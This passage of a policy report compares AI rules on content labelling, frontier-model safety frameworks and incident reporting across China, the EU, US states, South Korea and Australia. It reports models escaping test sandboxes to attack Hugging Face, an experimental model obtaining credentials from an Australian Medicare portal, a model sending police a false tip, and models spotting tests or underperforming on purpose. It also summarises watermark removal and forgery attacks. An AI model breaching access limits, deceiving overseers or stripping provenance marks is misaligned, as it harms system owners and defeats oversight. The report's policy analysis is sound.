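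Chinese officials have also begun to discuss the dangers missing from the standard, though mostly in guidance. TC260, the standards committee responsible for the chatbot test, published an AI safety framework in 2024. It did not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The third version, which the committee prepared with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and an appendix covers the risks of AI agents.

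Two weeks before that, a CAC official, Wang Lihong, had named "extreme loss of control" as a risk needing close attention. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang pointed to recent safety tests in which agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked real systems. In May, the CAC had issued joint guidelines under which developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

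Tests for such behaviour are less developed. In July the authorities started work on a safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes it as a response to concerns such as data leaks and made-up answers. Hu Naying (2026), in *AI越界警示*, wrote in October that China's methods still need work on the development stage, high-risk autonomous abilities and monitoring after launch. Hu helps lead safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute whose tests found some frontier models exceeding their permissions and attacking real systems. Hu wants highly autonomous models to be tested independently before release.

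A statute might eventually require them. The state planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on an AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### Labels in China, the EU, South Korea and India

Security tests reduce the harmful material that chatbots produce, but they do not help people recognize a convincing fake video, so governments have also turned to labels. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear. A hidden label is information that software can read, stored in the file's metadata (the data kept alongside the picture or sound) or embedded in the content itself as a faint pattern called a watermark.

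| | Who must label | What | How | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI services and online platforms; users must declare AI content they post | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Visible labels where people could be misled; hidden labels in metadata | 1 September 2025 |
| EU | Developers for hidden marks; deployers for visible notices | All synthetic content for hidden marks; deepfakes and some public-interest text for notices | Machine-readable marks; clear disclosure at first exposure | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from systems already on sale |
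| South Korea | Businesses that offer AI products or services | Generative output, with stricter rules for realistic fakes | Advance notice to users, plus a visible or machine-readable label | 22 January 2026, with fines suspended |
| India | Services that create or host the content; users of large platforms must declare it | Realistic synthetic audio, images and video | Prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata with an identifier | 20 February 2026 |

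China has the most detailed labelling rules. The CAC and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, and a compulsory technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), sets out the formats. The height of the lettering on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the shorter side, which is 54 pixels on a 1,080 by 1,920 image. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The hidden label records that AI made the file, which company's service produced it, and a reference number.

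Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they detect only traces of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content. One large exception lets users request a copy without the visible label, provided that the service explains their duty to label it and keeps a record for at least six months. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC has sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI over labels.

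Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives developers and deployers different duties. A developer must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing, such as spelling checkers, are exempt from marking. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though a discreet notice is enough for satire or an obviously artistic film. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a notice, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, as will be the case at most newspapers.

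A voluntary code of practice fills in the technical detail. Under its first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, developers would combine metadata with an invisible watermark, on the assumption that no single technique is good enough. They would also offer a free tool for checking content, and deployers would put a common icon on deepfakes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is more lenient about how businesses label AI output. A business may use a label that only machines can read if it also tells the user at least once, in words or speech, that AI made the output. If people could mistake a fake for reality, the notice must be clear to them. These duties apply to businesses that provide AI, so a person who makes a fake video with somebody else's app and posts it has no duty under the act.

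India's rules cover people who upload content as well as the services that generate it. Platforms with more than five million registered users must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label synthetic content. The rules don't cover text or ordinary edits such as correcting the colours of a photograph. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover a tenth of the picture. After objections, the government dropped that figure from the final version and required only that the label be prominent. This is easier for designers to work with, but it is harder to enforce.

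### Whether the marks survive

Metadata are easy to lose because screenshots do not copy them and many platforms strip them from uploads. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* posted a fake video from OpenAI's Sora, with its provenance metadata intact, on eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open. That autumn, the publication *Indicator* posted AI content more than 500 times across several platforms, which labelled only about 30% of the posts. Both tests took place before the EU and Indian duties applied, when the platforms were acting mainly on voluntary promises, so the results show how poorly those promises worked and may understate what the law can achieve.

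Watermarks survive copying better, but a determined attacker can remove them. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to watermarked images and had another model reconstruct them. This left the pictures looking much the same but removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by one robust method, compared with at most 3% for older attacks. The attack works less well on watermarks that change what is in the picture, but those are more intrusive.

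A text watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, so detecting it takes a long passage. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), John Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that software could still detect a watermark after people paraphrased the text, but needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words. Most social media posts are far shorter. Watermarks can also be forged. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev worked out the hidden pattern by querying a watermarked model. For less than $50, they could remove the mark or add it to other text, with an average success rate above 80%. Someone could use this method to make an authentic document look machine-made.

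Hidden labels can therefore help platforms sort most content, which comes from people who are not trying to hide anything. They are weak evidence against a fraudster, who can remove the label or use a downloadable model that does not add one.

### Whether labels change what people believe

A label that stays on the content may still have little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The argument moved opinions by almost ten points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone believed them. This does not necessarily mean the AI label failed, because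 an argument can be sound whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The results for fake evidence are more worrying. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession despite a warning that the video was fake, including some who accepted the warning. Each experiment had only a few hundred participants, but the results match older research on the difficulty of correcting false first impressions.

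Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In a study of almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that readers trusted headlines less when they were labelled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Altay and Gilardi concluded that readers assumed AI had done all the work. The distrust disappeared when the researchers explained that a journalist had used AI only to improve the style. China's rules and the EU's requirement for hidden marks mostly concern where content came from, so an honest newsroom's article and a forgery may carry the same label.

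A platform that labels only some AI fakes may also make the others more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, participants rated those without warnings as more accurate than they would have if no headlines had carried them. The study tested fact-check warnings, however, and AI labels may not have the same effect.

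## Safety duties on developers of frontier models

The EU, South Korea and three US states have written laws requiring developers to address dangers that China's chatbot standard leaves out, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers must plan for severe outcomes, test for them, and report the results to the public or a regulator. Most of these laws also let developers decide how much risk is too much.

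The state laws share a definition of "catastrophic risk" that first appeared in California's SB 53, which AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

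The words "single incident" exclude harm that adds up over many smaller incidents. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no one fraud would come near the limit. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader and covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea Article 32 |
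|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 22 January 2026 |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Public | Public | Public | Results go to the ministry |
| Tests for severe risks | Statutory duty | As the framework provides | As the framework provides | As the framework provides | Duty to assess risks |
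| Security of weights | Statutory duty | Part of the framework | Part of the framework | Part of the framework | No separate duty |
| Outside checks | Testing under the code, with exceptions | Disclosure of any testing | Disclosure of any testing | Disclosure of any testing; yearly audit | None |
| Report at release | To the AI Office | Public | Public | Public | None |
| Protection for staff | EU whistleblower law | Safety staff | None in the act | Safety staff | None in the article |

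In the three states, most of these duties apply only to large developers, those above the revenue threshold.

### The EU's two articles and the code of practice

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

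Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The statute covers each of these duties in a sentence or so. Independent experts filled in the detail in a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

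The legal duties are the same for Meta as for OpenAI, but signing the code changes how a company proves that it complies. A signatory can point to the code as evidence. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that have not signed must show by other means that they meet the statute, and can expect more requests for information. Following a harmonised standard will give a company more protection than signing the code, because such a standard carries a presumption of compliance that the code lacks.

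### Writing and publishing a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's account of how it finds, measures and limits severe risks. Several companies had published one before any law required it. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten matters. These include the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also address the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight during internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

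New York followed this text closely in the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten matters. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, so a few paragraphs of general method might satisfy California but not New York.

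New York also gave its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the power to write rules, including one that would make developers send the office their frameworks. The California Office of Emergency Services has no general power to write rules. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials. Illinois has a similar filing rule, and neither state's filing involves judging whether the model is safe.

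Signatories of the EU code send their framework to the AI Office, so the regulator doesn't have to start an investigation to get it. They publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public can read less than it can under California's SB 53. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as the developer describes what it left out and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

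South Korea's Article 32 is much shorter. A developer above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. The developer must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the article does not require it to publish anything.

### Evaluating models for dangerous abilities

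An evaluation for severe risks tries to find out what harm a model could cause, either through misuse or by acting on its own. To test for hacking, engineers can build an isolated network of vulnerable computers and see how far the model gets into it. To test for biological weapons, they can give a laboratory planning task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only internet search, and compare the results. The developer then checks the score against the threshold in its framework.

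Article 55 requires evaluations that follow standardised protocols and reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The code names four risks that signatories must always examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose.

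The state laws do not require any particular test. Each developer sets its own thresholds and explains how it will measure them in a framework, which it must then follow. If the framework calls for a short multiple-choice quiz on virology, giving the model that quiz satisfies the law, even though a good score is weak evidence that the model could help someone in a laboratory.

Even a serious test can understate what a model can do. Testers may give up before they find the right instructions, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said to testers that it suspected a test. The EU code requires testers to match the effort of a determined misuser and to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The state laws have no equivalent requirement, so this too depends on the framework.

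### Securing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Under the code, a signatory states which attackers its defences should stop, and these must include outside criminals and insiders. The commitment lapses for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little.

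SB 53 and its two successors leave more to the company. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by employees or outsiders, but the statutes set no minimum. A developer could write that it defends against ordinary criminals but not foreign intelligence services, and it would comply if it did what it wrote. Because the requirement covers only unreleased weights, it no longer applies to open-weight models once they are public. No security rule could help by then, so the decision to release matters far more for these models than for a model that stays on the company's servers.

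### Outside testers and auditors

An outside evaluator tests the model. An auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, and may never touch the model at all.

The EU code is the strictest on testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators examine a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company made an early and serious search and found nobody suitable. The second exception could apply often while there are few such evaluators. In California and New York, developers must explain in their frameworks how they approach the use of third parties, and disclose at release how far third parties were involved. It appears to be lawful for a developer not to involve them at all.

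The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

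*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit measures companies against their own standards. Even a thorough auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer with a weak framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before researchers changed the system there. The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result helps only partly, because an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

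Earlier drafts of New York's law also required third-party audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California has instead regulated the auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the assessment framework the first in the country. SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire anyone on the registry.

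### Reporting when a model comes out

Every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report includes basic details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluation, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the system card, the technical report that most leading companies already issue with a model.

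New York's version is nearly identical. Illinois requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can compare claims more easily. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the framework duties start a year later. The statute sets no later date for the release report, so the basic version appears to apply from 2027, although large developers would have no statutory framework to report against until 2028.

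A company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, so disclosure at release comes late. California's SB 53 does not count internal use as deployment, so internal use does not trigger a public report. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries in either state.

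Under the EU code, the regulator again receives more information than the public. A signatory gives the AI Office a detailed report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, normally before the model goes on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch.

### Protecting staff who raise concerns

Most of the evidence about whether a developer follows its framework is inside the company, so employees may be the only people who can contradict a published report. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but the law does not list newspapers. Large developers must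 also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

If an employee shows in court that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

California's AI law limits its whistleblower protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility to this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The definition probably excludes contractors, as well as an engineer who works on training speed and sees a colleague delete an alarming test result. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation. Protection is weakest for someone outside the safety team who sees a danger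 that breaks no rule, which is quite likely where companies write the rules.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text of the law, uses the same definition but also lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency. New York's act has no section on staff, but the state's general labour law already protects workers, including former employees and individual contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. This protection does not extend to reports of dangers that break no law.

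### Australia's six announced duties

The plan that Australia announced on 10 November 2026 would bring most of these duties into one national law, but the government has not introduced a bill. Frontier developers would have to:

1. maintain security controls while they develop and deploy a model
2. manage serious risks
3. let independent evaluators assess their models
4. report incidents rapidly
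5. publish their safety frameworks
6. keep up with standards as the government revises them

The sixth duty has no close counterpart in SB 53, which requires a developer to explain how it incorporates standards and best practices but not to adopt any particular one. The duty will add little to a published framework if the Australian standards turn out to be general, but if they are specific, a regulator could hold every developer to the same minimum and raise it over time.

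A new AI safety regulator would monitor compliance and could impose "significant" penalties, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. It would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute on technical oversight. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles wants closer cooperation among existing bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The plan came after a review of the OpenAI breach at a Medicare portal made 18 recommendations. Because that breach shaped it, the plan puts more weight on security and prompt notice than on protecting employees, which is not among the six duties.

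### Who decides when a developer must stop

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating it "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 required OpenAI to do whatever its published framework prescribes for such a model, but did not forbid the release.

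California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to put safeguards in place and submit to outside audits, and would have banned the release or use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California State Assembly (2025). It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened.

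Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which the California State Assembly calls a "very light-touch approach". In the last weeks before the vote, legislators dropped a plan for yearly independent audits from 2030. In New York, the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed that ban.

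No law now in force sets a numerical limit on catastrophic risk from a model. Aviation regulators require that failures that would destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but they have decades of data about engines and wings. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a language model will help to cause an epidemic, so a numerical limit would give a false impression of precision. "Unreasonable" risk is a vaguer test, but courts apply similar ones in negligence cases. The test would at least have let a judge overrule the company.

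The EU comes closest to requiring developers to stop when a model's risks are unacceptable. Under the code, a signatory divides each systemic risk into tiers and decides which are acceptable, leaving a margin for error. It has to justify these choices to the AI Office. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must act, which can mean withholding or withdrawing the model, and it may proceed only once the risk is acceptable again. The AI Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state can seek only financial penalties.

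### If the framework is weak

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it holds them to safety commitments they write themselves. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Suppose one company promises not to release a model that helps novices make a pathogen until its safeguards have survived 500 hours of expert attack, while a competitor promises to "consider appropriate mitigations". If both release such a model after 50 hours of testing, the first company has broken the law and faces a fine, but the competitor probably hasn't broken it.

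Developers can also change the commitments in their frameworks. SB 53 requires them to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve it, so a developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model and publish the justification afterwards. Some frameworks specify when their requirements may change. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

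Publicity creates some pressure in the other direction. Customers, investors and journalists can compare the frameworks, and a developer is prohibited from making materially false or misleading statements about its own. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandated transparency the right starting point, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but argues that California must strengthen its evaluation system for this to work. The state will also learn less if the frameworks are vague.

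Most published frameworks have scored badly. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new science. Almost none of them stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or named a capability that would make them pause development. A company may do more in practice than its framework promises, but the grades cover only the written text, which is what matters for a law that enforces those promises.

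The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on a wider range of conduct in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, with a C+ each.

### Compliance since SB 53 took effect

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53. According to Forlini, the document commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four risk categories, the same four listed in the EU code. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and their system cards contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleges that the company has broken the law at least three times.

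OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach, and says the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, for which OpenAI published a rating, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework and their results, so a tier recorded only in an internal file would not be enough. The missing tier for manipulation may matter less, because the law does not define persuasion by itself as a catastrophic risk.

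The omission was awkward because a real loss of control had just occurred. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach fell below SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, and Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

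Covered employees can sue over retaliation, but only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, but it did not announce a case over the missing risk tiers.

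## Reporting incidents to governments

Whether a government learns of an accident depends largely on how its law defines one. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, but California officials considered the breach too minor to require a report.

### What a reporting duty has to settle

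A reporting rule has to specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast, and what the recipient must do with the report. Suppose a supermarket chain uses a program to rank job applicants, and an update causes it to put everyone over 50 at the bottom. The chain may notice first because it sees the shortlists, but only the developer can find out whether other customers have the same fault. The EU's AI Act therefore requires the chain to immediately tell the developer and then the authorities, and requires the developer to file a report under Article 73.

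A reporting deadline can run from the event, from the day the company discovers it, or from the day the company is sure what happened. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the harm, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

The duties of the agency that receives a report also vary. Under Article 73, an EU authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. The developer must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the incident's cause. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such deadline. It keeps the reports out of public records and, from January 2027, publishes a yearly summary without names.

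### Definitions and deadlines

| Rule | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Developer of a high-risk system to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | Enacted; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 |
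| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents", with the same statutory definition | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies |
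| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | Frontier developer to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Enacted; applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea, Article 32 | No definition of a reportable incident | Developer above the compute threshold sends the results of its risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT | None for a single incident | Applies; fines suspended |

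Illinois has also chosen 72 hours and essentially California's definition, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. That definition covers:

- someone getting at a model's weights without permission, if death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion as elsewhere in the law
- loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury
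- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt. The others require a report only after a disaster, when a government would usually have heard about it anyway.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI intended it to use published statistics. When the model had trouble finding them, it gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to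 the government agency Services Australia, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

The model read internal files, obtained credentials and aggregate statistics, and saved files on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), the Australian government said the portal is separate from the systems for Medicare claims, payments and personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data were aggregated and later became public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). The harm was therefore small, but a model that can obtain credentials and write files on a government server could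 have caused more.

OpenAI found the episode only after the Hugging Face breach, when it searched billions of old training and evaluation runs. Its security team had written it up by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 10 September OpenAI e-mailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the e-mail.

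OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had considered the breach a technical matter and so wrote to a technical contact (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). In the e-mail, OpenAI also wrongly said that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. The company's public statement of 28 September said that the model had retrieved some.

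The e-mail came 84 days after the breach, and OpenAI took the first 55 of those days to record the incident. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the remaining 29. Anthropic had a similar problem when one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). If a company never discovers an incident because it doesn't search its logs, the deadline never starts, so a reporting duty needs to come with a monitoring duty.

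### Whether any law required a report

No law in the table clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. The next table shows when a report would have been due if the breach had met each definition. It assumes that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date that fits the documents, and that the New York law already applied.

| Rule | Does the breach meet the definition? | Report due from OpenAI if it did |
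|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | 27 August |
| EU, Article 55 | Doubtful | No fixed date in the Act; 17 August under the code |
| California | Apparently not | 27 August |
| New York | Apparently not | 15 August |
| South Korea | No definition to meet | No date |

Under California's SB 53, the breach looks like a loss of control, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. To fit the deception category, the model would have had to deceive OpenAI, not just get past another organisation's access controls, and do so in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The model's unreleased status made no difference, because the law covers internal use and requires a report to say whether the incident arose from it. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the state definition.

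Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and a model that looks up health spending for a training exercise is not one. Article 55 is harder to apply. The breach caused none of the harms in the statutory definition. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that they are not binding. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell this one. The AI Office opened an investigation after finding OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient, and the result may show how broadly the office interprets the duty to report.

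If the model had instead copied the medical records of a million patients, a developer covered by the Act in the EU might have to report it, because a breach of data protection law on that scale could count as an infringement of fundamental rights. In California, the developer would probably still not have to report it unless a court could value the loss of property at more than $1 billion.

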